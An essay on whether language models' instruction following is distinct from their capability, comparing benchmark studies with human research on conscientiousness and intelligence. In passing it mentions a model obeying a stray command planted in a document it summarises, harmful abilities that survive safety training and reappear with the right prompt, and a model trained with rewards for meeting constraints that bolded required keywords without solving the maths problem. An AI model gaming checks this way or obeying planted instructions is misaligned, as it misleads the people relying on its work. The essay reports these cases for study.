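# Is instruction compliance separable from capability in language models?

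## What it would mean for compliance to be separate from capability

A language model learns patterns from a large body of text and uses them to write more text. The chatbots most people know are language models trained further to follow instructions. Such a model can fail a task because it lacks the ability, or it can have the ability and still not do what the instruction asked. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) gave small models a school reading test with four options per question and asked for a wrong option. The smallest model still chose the right answer to 69% of the questions, compared with 70% when it was told to answer correctly.

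Psychologists treat conscientiousness, the trait of being orderly, dutiful, persistent and reliable, as distinct from intelligence, and a clever employee can still be careless. Language models may have a similar trait that is distinct from capability, or following instructions may just be one of the things that more capable models do better. Much of the disagreement arises because "separate" can refer to at least four different claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

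### "Cannot" and "does not"

Capability is what a model can do when it attempts the task that a test scores. Compliance is how reliably a model follows instructions that it is able to follow.

Saying that a model is "trying" does not require believing that it has intentions. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, hold that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it tried, and they define trying in a deliberately thin way. A model is trying to add if "it is adding" explains its output better than any rival explanation does. If it is adding, changing the numbers should change the output, and rewording the question with the same numbers should not. In their example, the prompt is "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" and the model answers 57, which happens to be the correct sum. The answer would presumably still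 be 57 if 23 were changed to 24, so the exchange is no evidence that the model can add. Here the model complies fully without showing any ability, whereas the small model in the reading test showed its ability but did not comply. Harding and Sharadin concede that behaviour alone will often be consistent with more than one explanation.

A single accuracy score doesn't distinguish a lack of capability from a failure to comply. Suppose a test has 100 questions and asks for each answer as one letter, and the marking program accepts only a letter. A model that knows 60 of the answers and always replies with a letter would score 60. So would a model that knows all 100 but writes a paragraph instead of a letter 40 times.

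A test that asks for wrong answers doesn't by itself separate compliance from capability, because a model that knows nothing and picks at random among four options will be wrong three times in four and look fairly obedient. Farajidizaji and Raina avoid this by counting only the questions that a model answers correctly under the normal instruction. Their instruction-following failure rate is the share of those questions on which the model still gives its usual answer when instructed to give a different one. The rate was 96% for the smallest model on the reading test.

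The same split occurs in ordinary use. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a business summary limited to 100 words, which can be accurate but too long, or short enough but wrong. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) measures compliance directly, regardless of correctness, by crediting any answer of the type the instruction requires, such as the wrong capital city for a question whose answer is a capital.

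Compliance in this sense is close to what measurement researchers call a propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) defines capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) add that more of a capability never lowers the chance of success, whereas a system can have too much or too little of a propensity. Compliance fits that description, because a model that obeys a stray command inside a document it is supposed to be summarising has too much of it. They also argue that existing tests of propensity mix it up with capability whenever some test situations are harder than others.

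### How models learn to follow instructions, and how researchers compare them

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers build a model. In pre-training, they train the model on billions or trillions of examples, which produces a base model. A base model continues the text it is given. If that text is an exam question, the model may answer it or write another question, since exam papers often contain several.

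Post-training turns a pretrained model into something people can use. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and is usually called instruction tuning when the examples pair instructions with suitable responses. Reinforcement learning rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward can come from human preferences or, in fields such as mathematics and programming, from a program that checks the answer. Much recent progress has come from reasoning models, which learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

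Language models get most of their knowledge from pre-training and mostly learn to do what the user asks afterwards, which is a rough reason to expect compliance and capability to be separate. This division is imprecise, because the later stages do more than teach compliance. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use.

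With base models, too, it is easy to mistake a failure to comply with a test's instructions for a lack of capability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a false-belief test, which measures whether the test-taker understands that another person can be mistaken. A base model that cannot reply in the required format may still assign a higher probability to the right completion than to the wrong one. Psychologists and linguists would say that the model has the competence but its performance hides it.

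A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. An instruction-following test is a benchmark whose scoring rule checks whether the output meets stated requirements, called constraints, such as a maximum length, a format or a list of words to include.

Researchers study traits in language models much as psychologists study them in people, by giving many models the same benchmarks and looking at which scores rise and fall together. A correlation of 1 between two benchmarks means that their scores fall exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Benchmark scores tend to correlate positively whatever the subject. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.56 between pairs of tests in one earlier study and 0.73 in another. When nearly all scores correlate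 positively, one unobserved variable, called a latent factor, can summarize much of the pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one such factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. As a statistical term, "general capability" means a factor of this kind.

Giving models psychological tests designed for people has a well-known weakness. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner et al., 2025) compares it to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where the device may well show a number even though the robot has no pulse. Psychologists calibrate these tests on human populations, and the scores keep their usual meaning only for test-takers in whom the questions relate to the underlying trait in the same way, a requirement called measurement invariance. A chatbot's answers to a conscientiousness questionnaire therefore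 provide very little evidence. Comparing models with people can suggest what to look for, but the evidence has to come from how models behave on tasks.

### Four claims under one word

Someone who calls compliance separable from capability could mean any of these:

- *Imperfect correlation.* Across many models, compliance scores do not rise and fall exactly with capability scores.
- *A compliance factor.* Once general capability is taken out, several different compliance tests still rise and fall together.
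- *Separate training effects.* Some kinds of training move compliance and leave capability where it was, or the reverse.
- *Failure within ability.* A single model, on items that it can solve, does not do what the instruction asks.

Correlations and factors describe a population of models, training effects describe how one model changes over time, and failure within ability describes one model at one moment. They need not all support the same conclusion about whether compliance is separable from capability, and it is easy to construct cases in which they don't.

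Imperfect correlation is the easiest of the four to find, because measurement error alone can produce it. Purpura and colleagues count 541 prompts in IFEval, a widely used instruction-following test. Two models that would each comply with 80% of all possible such prompts could easily score two or three percentage points apart on those 541. Among models of similar strength, chance differences that large will change the ranking and pull the correlation below 1, even if every model follows every instruction it can.

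A compliance factor is stronger evidence than a result on one test, because luck on one test does not carry over to the next. But the tests may share only a narrow skill. If they all rely on word limits, a model that counts badly will lose marks on every one, and a common factor will appear even though each failure comes from a lack of ability. The factor also does not show that any known training method could change it without also changing capability.

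If compliance tests share a factor beyond capability, their average correlates less than perfectly with capability, but the shortfall can be tiny. Suppose general capability accounts for 81% of the variation in each test, the compliance factor for 9%, and noise for 10%. The average of many such tests then correlates with capability at about 0.95, and most readers would call the two the same thing. Yet among models of equal capability, any two of the tests still correlate at 0.47. A high correlation between compliance and capability is therefore poor evidence against a compliance factor.

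Training can affect compliance and capability separately without this showing up in a comparison of released models. If every developer used the same final instruction tuning, and every model then followed all the instructions it was able to follow, released models would not differ in compliance. There would be no variation to correlate and no factor to find. A researcher with access to the models before this tuning could still discover that it had changed compliance a great deal and knowledge hardly at all.

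Harding and Sharadin think that, for harmful abilities, reinforcement learning from human feedback changes how often a model tries but leaves its success when it tries mostly untouched. They point out that modest further training undoes the effect and that the right prompt gets around it, which would be odd if the ability were gone. Capability can also improve without compliance improving. Farajidizaji and Raina cite work on reasoning models in which stronger mathematics did not necessarily bring better adherence to the user's constraints.

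Models can fail to follow instructions they are able to follow even when capability and compliance are perfectly correlated across models. For example, suppose three hypothetical models can solve 70%, 80% and 90% of a set of questions. On the questions they can solve, they follow an instruction to choose a wrong option 20%, 50% and 80% of the time. The correlation between capability and compliance is exactly 1, so a second factor would explain no further variation. If training always moved models along that same line, it would not separate the two either. Yet the weakest model fails to comply on four out of five questions that it can answer.

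On Farajidizaji and Raina's reading test, the smallest model failed to follow instructions 96% of the time, while the largest, which was also the most accurate, failed 4% of the time. These results support their conclusion that task competence and instruction following are "distinct abilities" when the claim is about how a small model handles a question it can answer. When the claim is about differences between models, the results lean against it, because the models that knew more mostly complied more.

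### Understanding an instruction is an ability too

The smallest model may have failed to register the word "incorrectly", or registered it too weakly to affect the answer. If so, by the definitions above, it could not follow the instruction, and its failure counts as a failure of capability rather than compliance.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the OpenAI paper that introduced the code-writing model Codex, gives an early definition of a model that can do what the user wants but does something else. Besides producing the unwanted output, the model must be capable of producing the output the user would prefer and of telling apart situations in which the user wants one or the other. The second condition treats understanding the request as an ability, so if a model lacks that ability, its failure counts as incapacity.

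In the experiment, Codex wrote worse code after examples with subtle bugs than after clean ones, and adding a line that asked for correct code helped only a little. Its output after clean examples showed that it could write better code. For the other condition, the researchers assumed that a little fine-tuning would teach the model to detect such an instruction. This assumption is plausible, but they did not test it, and the argument needs both conditions to hold.

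Better evidence would come from models that demonstrably know what the instruction requires but don't follow it. *Absurd World* (2026) cites benchmark results in which models state a rule correctly and then break it while carrying out the task. This is about as close as a behavioural test can get to showing non-compliance that isn't caused by a lack of capability, although a sceptic could reply that following a rule through several steps is a different ability from stating it.

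Following an instruction also takes skills beyond those needed for the underlying task. In *KCIF*, Murthy, Kumar and colleagues (2024) had models answer multiple-choice questions and then alter the answer, for example by printing it backwards or in alternating capitals. They sort the mistakes into knowledge errors and instruction-following errors, and one response can contain both. But a model that prints the correct answer without reversing it may have disregarded the instruction or may be bad at reversing strings, and either counts as an instruction-following error. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that tests with complex instructions offer few ways to distinguish a misread request from missing knowledge or accumulated small errors.

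At the extremes, the boundary between compliance and capability becomes a matter of definition. If someone describes every failure to comply as a lack of the ability to comply, then compliance is part of capability by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. At the opposite extreme, one could insist that a model still has an ability that no prompt can elicit. Harding and Sharadin consider a model trained so effectively that no prompt will get it to produce hate speech. Most people would say that this model has lost the ability, and Harding and Sharadin admit that the case is a problem for their account.

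*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* offers a practical rule between these extremes. A model counts as able to do something if a modest intervention brings out the behaviour, such as a better prompt or fine-tuning on far less data than pre-training used. The smallest model on the reading test has been only partly checked in this way. Farajidizaji and Raina tried three wordings, one of which spelled out the steps (work out which option is correct, do not select it, select another), but the wording made little difference on that test. They did not try fine-tuning, and they say that their measures show when a model fails to follow the instruction but not why.

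## Ability and conscientiousness as predictors of human performance

Psychologists treat conscientiousness as separate from intelligence mainly because the two traits barely correlate and because conscientiousness predicts how well people do at school and at work even among people of equal intelligence. Hundreds of studies address these claims, and most of the disagreement is about how large the effects are and how they combine.

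Conscientiousness is one of the Big Five, the broad traits that most personality questionnaires measure. The others are openness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. According to its abstract, *Big five personality traits and performance* (2022) combined 54 earlier reviews covering 554,778 people. Of the five traits, conscientiousness correlated most strongly with performance, at 0.19.

### School grades

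In *A Meta-Analysis of the Five-Factor Model of Personality and Academic Performance*, Poropat (2009) pooled the results of many studies, covering more than 70,000 students for some traits. In secondary schools, academic performance correlated at 0.21 with conscientiousness (35 studies, nearly 32,000 students) and at 0.24 with intelligence (17 studies, more than 12,000 students), according to Poropat's figures as reported in *Social and Emotional Skills Predict Postsecondary Enrollment and Retention* (Walton, Allen and colleagues, 2023). Where Poropat could check, the link between conscientiousness and academic performance was largely independent of intelligence.

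In later work, ability is a clearly stronger predictor than conscientiousness, although those two figures are almost equal. Mammadov (2022), in *The Big Five Personality Traits and Academic Performance*, pooled 267 samples with 413,074 people. Ackerman and Kanfer (2025), in *Cognitive Ability and Non-Ability Trait Predictors of Academic Achievement*, report that cognitive ability explained 17.6% of the variance in academic performance in Mammadov's data. For a single predictor, the variance explained is the square of its correlation, so this is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.42. The five personality traits together explained another 10.2%, most of which came from conscientiousness.

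### What conscientiousness adds to ability

Incremental validity is how much a second measure improves prediction when the first is already in use. For example, Friedrich and Schütz (2023), in *Predicting School Grades*, analysed data on 3,775 German students in their 13th year of school. Intelligence correlated with mathematics grades at 0.33 and conscientiousness at 0.26. The two traits correlated with each other at −0.04, indistinguishable from zero.

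Call the first two correlations r₁ and r₂, and the correlation between the traits r₁₂. A regression that uses both traits then explains this share of the variance in grades:

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2 × r₁ × r₂ × r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

With the numbers above, that is (0.109 + 0.068 + 0.007) / 0.998, or 18.4%. Intelligence alone explains 10.9%, so conscientiousness adds 7.5 percentage points. That is slightly more than the 6.8% it explains by itself, because the traits correlate slightly negatively.

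The gain depends heavily on r₁₂. If both traits predicted grades as well as before but correlated with each other at 0.5, conscientiousness would add only 1.2 points. At 0.8 it would add practically nothing, because any measure that correlated with intelligence at 0.8 and had no effect of its own would be expected to correlate with grades at about 0.26.

The case for treating conscientiousness as a second trait relies on it being nearly uncorrelated with intelligence, and the evidence for this is good. Friedrich and Schütz cite a recent meta-analysis that found no overall correlation, although orderliness goes with slightly lower intelligence and a sense of competence with slightly higher intelligence. *Is There Evidence for Intelligence-by-Conscientiousness Interaction in the Prediction of Change* (Hufer-Thamm, Starr and Steinmayr, 2023) found a correlation of 0.05 in a younger German sample.

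The gain also depends on what else is in the regression. Ackerman and Kanfer gave 910 students near Atlanta a broad set of ability tests at the start of high school, along with questionnaires on personality, interests and motivation. Four years later they had full transcripts for 738 of them. Questionnaire scores still correlated with later achievement, but they added less to the prediction once the regression included all the ability tests. Ackerman and Kanfer warn that a single test, such as one of only abstract patterns, misses verbal and mathematical ability and can distort the comparison.

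Rost and Feng (2024), in *Academic Self-Concept Wins the Race*, got a more negative result with 791 Chinese adolescents. After they accounted for each student's opinion of their own ability in a subject, conscientiousness and three related traits added nothing to the prediction of grades. I don't think this counts heavily against conscientiousness, since students base their opinion of their own ability partly on past grades, and conscientiousness may have helped produce those grades.

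### Job performance

For many years the standard figures on job performance came from a 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter, who put its correlation with cognitive ability at 0.51. *Testing Relations of Crystallized and Fluid Intelligence and the Incremental Predictive Validity* (Hagmann-von Arx, Gygi and colleagues, 2016) reports that conscientiousness explained a further 10% of the variance.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022) that most estimates of how well selection measures predict job performance were too high. They revised the correlation for ability down to 0.31. Their estimate for conscientiousness was 0.19, or 0.25 when the questionnaire asked specifically about behaviour at work.

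The dispute is about a statistical correction. Employers select whom they hire, so employees usually vary less than the applicants did, which lowers the correlation. Researchers adjust for this by raising the observed correlation. If a firm hires the top half of applicants on a test score alone, the standard deviation of scores among those hired is 60% of that among all applicants, and the correction raises the correlation by about two-thirds.

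In most studies, though, researchers tested existing employees whom the firm had hired by some other method, such as an interview. If interview ratings correlate with the test at 0.5 or less, and the firm hired more than a tenth of its applicants, the standard deviation falls by no more than about 10%. Earlier meta-analyses had applied the large correction to both kinds of study. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), a follow-up by the same researchers, estimates that about 80% of the studies were of existing employees.

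Critics replied that the range of test scores can be badly restricted among existing employees too. Sackett and colleagues agree, but only for firms that hired a tenth of applicants or fewer using a method that correlated above 0.7 with the test. The average study seems unlikely to meet both conditions. Their 2023 article also reports a meta-analysis of 113 studies from this century, which found an even lower correlation between ability and job performance, 0.23. One suggested reason is that the older data came mostly from manufacturing jobs, whereas performance in many current jobs includes teamwork.

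If the two traits are uncorrelated, the 2022 figures imply that ability explains 9.6% of the variance in job performance and conscientiousness explains another 3.6%. Each share is a little over a third of what the 1998 figures implied, so the ratio between them is about the same. Neither trait predicts very well how a particular person will do in a job.

### Grades, tests and best efforts

Conscientiousness predicts school grades much better than it predicts standardised test scores. Rost and Feng cite a meta-analysis that found correlations of 0.28 with grades and 0.13 with tests. Hufer-Thamm and colleagues note that intelligence, by contrast, correlates more strongly with standardised tests than with grades, with correlations as high as 0.74 in some cases.

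A grade covers months of homework, class participation and preparation, and it depends partly on the teacher's judgement. Students who finish work on time and check it for mistakes benefit throughout that period. A standardised test lasts a few hours and is scored with a marking key, so these habits affect the result less.

Those habits still affect how much a student has learned by the day of the test. Walton and colleagues mention a study in which conscientiousness correlated at 0.27 with scores on the ACT, an American college admissions test. That is as high as its usual correlation with grades. Other studies have found no relationship between conscientiousness and scores on some admissions tests. Conscientiousness therefore predicts grades better than test scores on average, but not for every test.

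Researchers on hiring similarly distinguish maximum performance, which is what people achieve when they try as hard as they can, from typical performance, which is their average over a long period when effort varies. Sackett and colleagues illustrate maximum performance with a large US Army study from the 1980s, in which soldiers did tasks such as repairing a broken radio while a trained observer filled in a checklist. Most soldiers will do their best for a short time under observation, so Sackett and colleagues expect ability to matter more in that setting than in everyday work, where effort also affects the result.

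School grades are closer to typical performance and standardised tests to maximum performance, which fits the correlations. But even an intelligence test may not capture a student's best effort. Friedrich and Schütz point out that their test had no consequences for the students, so the more conscientious ones may have tried harder and scored better. This could have hidden a real negative correlation between intelligence and conscientiousness.

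### Do the traits add or multiply?

In the regression above, a given increase in conscientiousness raises the predicted grade by the same amount for every student. Older theories of work motivation supposed instead that ability and motivation amplify each other, often written as performance = ability × motivation. On that view, working harder helps the most able students most, and ability does little for a student who does no work.

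A third possibility is compensation, where hard work helps weaker students most because stronger ones can get by without it. In one version, the intelligence compensation hypothesis, less able people become more conscientious to keep up. That would produce a negative correlation between the traits, but as described above, most studies find no such correlation.

To compare these possibilities, researchers add a product term to the regression:

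grade = b₀ + b₁ × ability + b₂ × conscientiousness + b₃ × ability × conscientiousness

If b₃ is zero, the effects of the two traits add. If it is positive, each trait strengthens the effect of the other, and if it is negative, one makes up for a lack of the other.

Friedrich and Schütz found a positive interaction between intelligence and conscientiousness in mathematics, German and biology, but no significant interaction in English. They measured intelligence with word and figure analogies, and conscientiousness with four questionnaire items that only 1,714 of the 3,775 students answered. The interaction explained an extra 0.8% of the variance in grades in both mathematics and biology, and 2.2% in German. In biology, it held for men but not for women, who did better when they were conscientious, whatever their intelligence.

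They also reviewed seven earlier studies. All the studies that used grades found that the traits reinforced each other, while most of those that used achievement tests found no interaction.

Hufer-Thamm and colleagues followed 1,043 younger students from a German twin study, using one twin from each pair. The students came from all types of school, and the data included their grades at about ages 11, 13 and 15. In mathematics the product term was negative, which suggests compensation. In German there was no significant interaction, and neither trait predicted how grades changed over time.

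The evidence for compensation in that study is weak. The p-value was 0.046, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and the researchers tested four interactions. Adding the product term also made the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit with a penalty for complexity, very slightly worse. Answers to the three questions about conscientiousness were also rather inconsistent, with a reliability of 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

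The evidence favours the view that ability and conscientiousness mildly reinforce each other, at least for grades among older students in academic schools. The small size of the product term is not strong evidence that their effects simply add. If grades were exactly ability times conscientiousness, and the two were independent, each with a standard deviation equal to 30% of its mean, a regression with no product term would still capture about 96% of the predictable variance. The remaining 4% is about what Friedrich and Schütz found in mathematics, where the product term supplied 0.8 of the 19.3 percentage points of variance explained.

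Grades also have no natural scale. Taking logarithms turns a product into a sum, so the effects of two traits can multiply on one grading scale and add on another. The dispute is therefore partly about how schools award marks.

### Personality questionnaires given to language models

Nearly all of this research measures conscientiousness by asking people about themselves. The four items in Friedrich and Schütz's study include "I complete tasks thoroughly" and "I make plans and carry them out". People can flatter themselves in their answers, but the answers predict grades and job performance, so they must contain some information about behaviour. Many researchers have given the same questionnaires to language models.

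In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on personality, emotion, values and well-being. They presented one item at a time and asked for a single number. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model and looked for patterns across the 45 scores.

The first component, the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation, accounted for 47.1% of the variance, and the second accounted for 12.0%. The first component had a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value with 32 of the 45 questionnaires. These included tests of mindfulness and the need for certainty, as well as a general personality inventory, which measure quite different things in people.

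It is only partly clear what the component reflects. Models at one end agreed more readily with statements about feelings and bodily sensations, such as grief or dizziness. When the researchers told the models to answer as a typical human would, answers to some items differed less from model to model. A score based on those items correlated with the component at 0.86. This makes sense if models differ in how readily they describe experiences as their own.

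The other identifiable influence was social desirability, the tendency to give answers that sound good. Three psychology students rated 289 of the items on six properties, including how much each item concerned inner life and how desirable it was to agree with it. Both properties helped predict how an item related to the component, but all six together explained only 22.1% of the differences between items.

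A shared component could be a real trait, and the study does not compare the models' answers with how they behave on tasks. But declining to say it feels dizzy does not make a model careful or careless. If similar habits affect its answers about thoroughness, a higher conscientiousness score may only mean that its developer trained it to describe itself differently. Even closely related models can describe themselves very differently. On a component that ran from about −10 to 8 across all 50 models, GPT-5.4 scored 1.4 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.3.

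The wording of the prompt causes a separate problem. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) told 13 small open models to take on one of five personas (descriptions of a person) and answer two personality questionnaires. For each persona and item, they used five equivalent versions each of the persona text, the task instruction, the item and the answer labels (such as 1 to 5 or A to E). Combining these gives 625 prompts that should produce the same answer.

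On the Big Five questionnaire, the answers to two prompts that differed only in meaningless ways were on average between half a step and one full step apart on a five-point scale, depending on the model. In most models, changing the instruction or the option labels moved the answers more than rewording the persona or the question did. For a substantial share of items, these changes explained more of the variation in answers than the choice of persona, the only thing that should have affected them.

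The largest models in the study did better but still failed some items in this way. They had only 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the researchers had switched off their reasoning. The researchers also read the answers from the probabilities a model assigned to each option, and these answers can differ from what the model would write. The results may therefore overstate the problem for the strongest models.

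Schwager and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may be part of the cause, because it trains models to follow the requested format so strongly that the format competes with the persona. They did not test this. If they are right, a conscientiousness questionnaire partly measures how a model responds to formatting instructions. That is closer to compliance than what the questions ask about, but the resulting score would be very hard to interpret as a measure of compliance.

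### What carries over to language models

The two-predictor regression carries over well to language models. Capability replaces intelligence, compliance replaces conscientiousness, and the outcome is how well a model does some job that people want done. If adding compliance to a regression that already includes capability improves the prediction, that is some evidence of a second trait. Compliance has to be measured from behaviour, such as whether an answer keeps to a stated word limit.

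The choice of outcome will probably matter as much for models as it does for people. A model's maximum performance is roughly the best result researchers can get with careful prompting and several attempts, while its typical performance is what ordinary users get from ordinary requests. If compliance resembles conscientiousness, it should add more to predictions of typical performance than of maximum performance, so researchers who look only at the best results could miss its contribution.

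The dispute about multiplication mostly doesn't carry over to language models, because the scoring rule often determines whether capability and compliance multiply, whatever causes a model to fail. On a test that accepts only answers in the required format, a model that knows 80% of the answers and follows the format half the time will score 40%, if the two kinds of failure are independent.

The most important difference between people and models is that ability and conscientiousness are almost uncorrelated in people, while the models that knew more mostly complied more on Farajidizaji and Raina's reading test. When two predictors are correlated, errors in measuring one can make the other seem to improve predictions when it doesn't.

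For example, suppose compliance is nothing but capability. Suppose also that a capability test, a compliance test and the outcome each correlate at 0.9 with a model's true capability, and that the rest of each score is independent noise. The capability test alone would explain 65.6% of the variance in the outcome. Adding the compliance test would raise this to 72.5%, but only because it is a second noisy measurement of capability. That gain of 6.9 points is almost as large as the 7.5 points that conscientiousness added for the German students.

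Conscientiousness can't be a proxy for badly measured intelligence in this way, because the two are barely correlated. For models, the best protection is to measure ability broadly, as Ackerman and Kanfer recommend for students. If the researcher in this example averaged four equally good capability tests, the false gain would shrink from 6.9 points to 0.9.

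## How compliance is scored and whether it is one thing

Scores on instruction-following tests depend on things besides compliance, such as whether the model can count and how many requirements each prompt contains. This makes it harder to tell whether compliance is a single trait. A model that keeps to word limits but ignores formats may not have one overall level of compliance.

### From prompt to score

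A test item combines an ordinary request with one or more constraints. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word more than once. A program can check this constraint by splitting the reply into words and looking for repeats.

IFEval, which Zhou and colleagues released in 2023, made automated compliance checks popular. It uses a short Python function to check each type of constraint, such as a length limit or a required keyword. Purpura and colleagues count 25 types in it and an average of 1.54 constraints per prompt.

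*LexInstructEval* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) breaks each constraint into the part of the text to examine, the comparison to make and the value to compare it with. If the reply must contain exactly five sentences, a program splits it into sentences, counts them and tests whether the count equals 5. When a rule applies to every paragraph, the reply fails the rule if any paragraph breaks it. Human experts agreed with the program on 97% of a sample of 500 cases.

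It is hard to write a program that checks whether a reply keeps an apologetic tone, so for constraints like this researchers use a second language model as a judge. *FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) starts with a simple request and adds one constraint at a time. The judge sees every version of the request and the model's reply to the last one, then answers yes or no on whether the reply meets each constraint.

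Judge models make more mistakes than programs do. Purpura and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge some of the constraints in their test, MOSAIC. Its agreement with two human experts was 0.82 and 0.83, while the experts' agreement with each other was 0.94. Some of the mistakes are systematic, and Ren and colleagues cite evidence that judges prefer longer answers. If two tests use the same judge, models that write longer answers may score higher on both, and the scores will correlate for a reason unrelated to compliance.

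Strict scoring checks the reply exactly as the model wrote it. Loose scoring also checks cleaned-up copies, for example without the first line or without bold type, and gives credit if any version passes. Suppose a prompt asks for JSON, a data format that programs read, and the model writes "Here is your JSON:" above a correct answer. The reply fails under strict scoring and passes under loose scoring. Strict scoring makes more sense if a program will read the output, since the extra line would probably cause an error.

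The last step is to combine the results. A constraint-level score is the share of all constraints the model met. A prompt-level score is the share of prompts for which it met every constraint.

### Scores of leading models

By 2025, IFEval no longer distinguished leading models. Pyatkin and colleagues report that many models scored above 80%, including some with only 2 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They attribute this to overfitting, meaning models had become good at IFEval's 25 types of constraint without becoming equally good at new ones.

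Their replacement, IFBench, has 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint. The requests come from real conversations with chatbots, and human annotators checked that each constraint made sense for its request. A model passes a prompt only if it satisfies every constraint, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *IFBench* page. In 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%.

Scores have since risen a great deal. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* ranks Grok 4.3 first at 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3, both at 82.9%. The gap is about one prompt on a test of 300.

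Harder tests leave more room for improvement. The data company Surge AI reports that Qwen 3.8 Max scores 45.5% on its ComplexConstraints test, roughly 90% of the leading score, so the best model scores only about 50%.

### Meeting every constraint at once

Prompt-level scores fall quickly as the number of constraints grows. If a model meets each constraint with probability p, and its failures are independent, its chance of meeting all n constraints is pⁿ. At 95% per constraint, it meets all ten constraints in a prompt only about 60% of the time.

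| Chance of meeting each constraint | All of 3 | All of 10 | All of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 82% |

Counting a prompt as passed only when the response meets every constraint makes small differences between models look large. If failures are independent, two models that meet 95% and 99% of individual constraints will pass about 60% and 90% of prompts with ten constraints each.

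Failures may well not be independent. Suppose again that a model meets 95% of constraints and that each prompt has ten. If it ignores the whole list on 5% of prompts and meets every constraint on the rest, it will pass 95% of prompts. If it always meets nine of the constraints and meets the tenth half the time, it will pass 50%. The first pattern looks like a lapse in compliance, while the second looks more like trouble with one skill. Comparing the per-constraint and per-prompt scores can therefore help to show why a model fails.

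Jiang and colleagues report both a hard and a soft satisfaction rate. The hard rate is the fraction of prompts for which a model meets every constraint, and the soft rate is the fraction of all constraints it meets. All 13 models they tested performed substantially worse as they added constraints, up to a maximum of five. Some decline in the hard rate is almost inevitable, even if a model meets each constraint as often as before, so only a fall in the soft rate shows that longer lists make a model worse at individual constraints.

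### How ability affects the score

Many constraints are hard to meet even for a model that complies as well as it can. IFBench includes instructions to keep a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions and to write every Nth word in French. These require counting and planning ahead, and a model that writes its answer one word at a time can't fix an earlier sentence.

Pyatkin and colleagues report that a version of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, met 94% of IFEval's format constraints and 69% of its length constraints. On IFBench, it met 45% of the counting constraints, 13% of those about sentences and 7% of those that involved manipulating words. Because the model followed nearly all the format instructions, it was not ignoring instructions in general, and its low scores are probably due in large part to a lack of skill. Practice may also explain some of the difference, because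 developers often train models on constraints like those in IFEval.

The same researchers found that most models got the same easy prompts right and the same hard ones wrong. If models failed mostly because they missed instructions at random, the failures would be spread more evenly across prompts.

One of MOSAIC's constraints shows how demanding an innocent-looking instruction can be. It asks for a Flesch Reading Ease score between 70 and 80, which comes from this formula:

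score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

To meet this constraint at 12 words per sentence, a text has to average between 1.36 and 1.47 syllables per word, which few human writers could do without calculating. The seven models that Purpura and colleagues tested scored between 42% and 81% on it, with some credit for near misses. In most of the models, success at this constraint also correlated negatively with success at including required keywords. That makes sense because keywords such as "performance" and "innovation" have three or four syllables, which raises the average.

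Scores can also be too high. All seven models met the instruction to use positive language more than 99% of the time, but the task was to write things like marketing emails, which tend to be positive anyway. *Harness-IF* (2026), a test for coding agents, deals with this by labelling each instruction by whether it matches the model's usual behaviour, goes against it or is neutral. Instructions that go against a model's habits are the best test of compliance. For the others, researchers would need to know how often the model meets the constraint without being asked.

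The automatic checks also don't measure whether the model did the task. Pyatkin and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning that rewarded them for meeting constraints, and they show one reply to a mathematics problem. The prompt also required certain keywords, at least 972 words and at least six highlighted sections. The model repeatedly wrote the keywords in bold and didn't solve the problem.

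### Do models that follow one kind of instruction follow others?

Purpura and colleagues built MOSAIC to compare constraints directly. Each prompt asks for a short business text, such as a product review or an internal memo, and lists from 1 to 20 constraints drawn from a pool of 21. They balanced the 4,000 prompts so that each constraint appears about equally often in short and long lists, and near the start and the end of a list. In November 2025 they tested seven models, all now well behind the best models.

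The results varied a lot by constraint. When asked for a list with dashes, Llama 3.3 70B complied 99% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 66% and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 only 7%. These models could presumably all type a dash, but the program only counts lines that begin with one, so a neat list with asterisks would fail.

Purpura and colleagues conclude that compliance is "not a monolithic capability". Uneven scores are weak evidence for this, since some constraints are harder than others. If compliance is one trait, models that do well on one kind of constraint should also tend to do well on others, however difficult each kind is.

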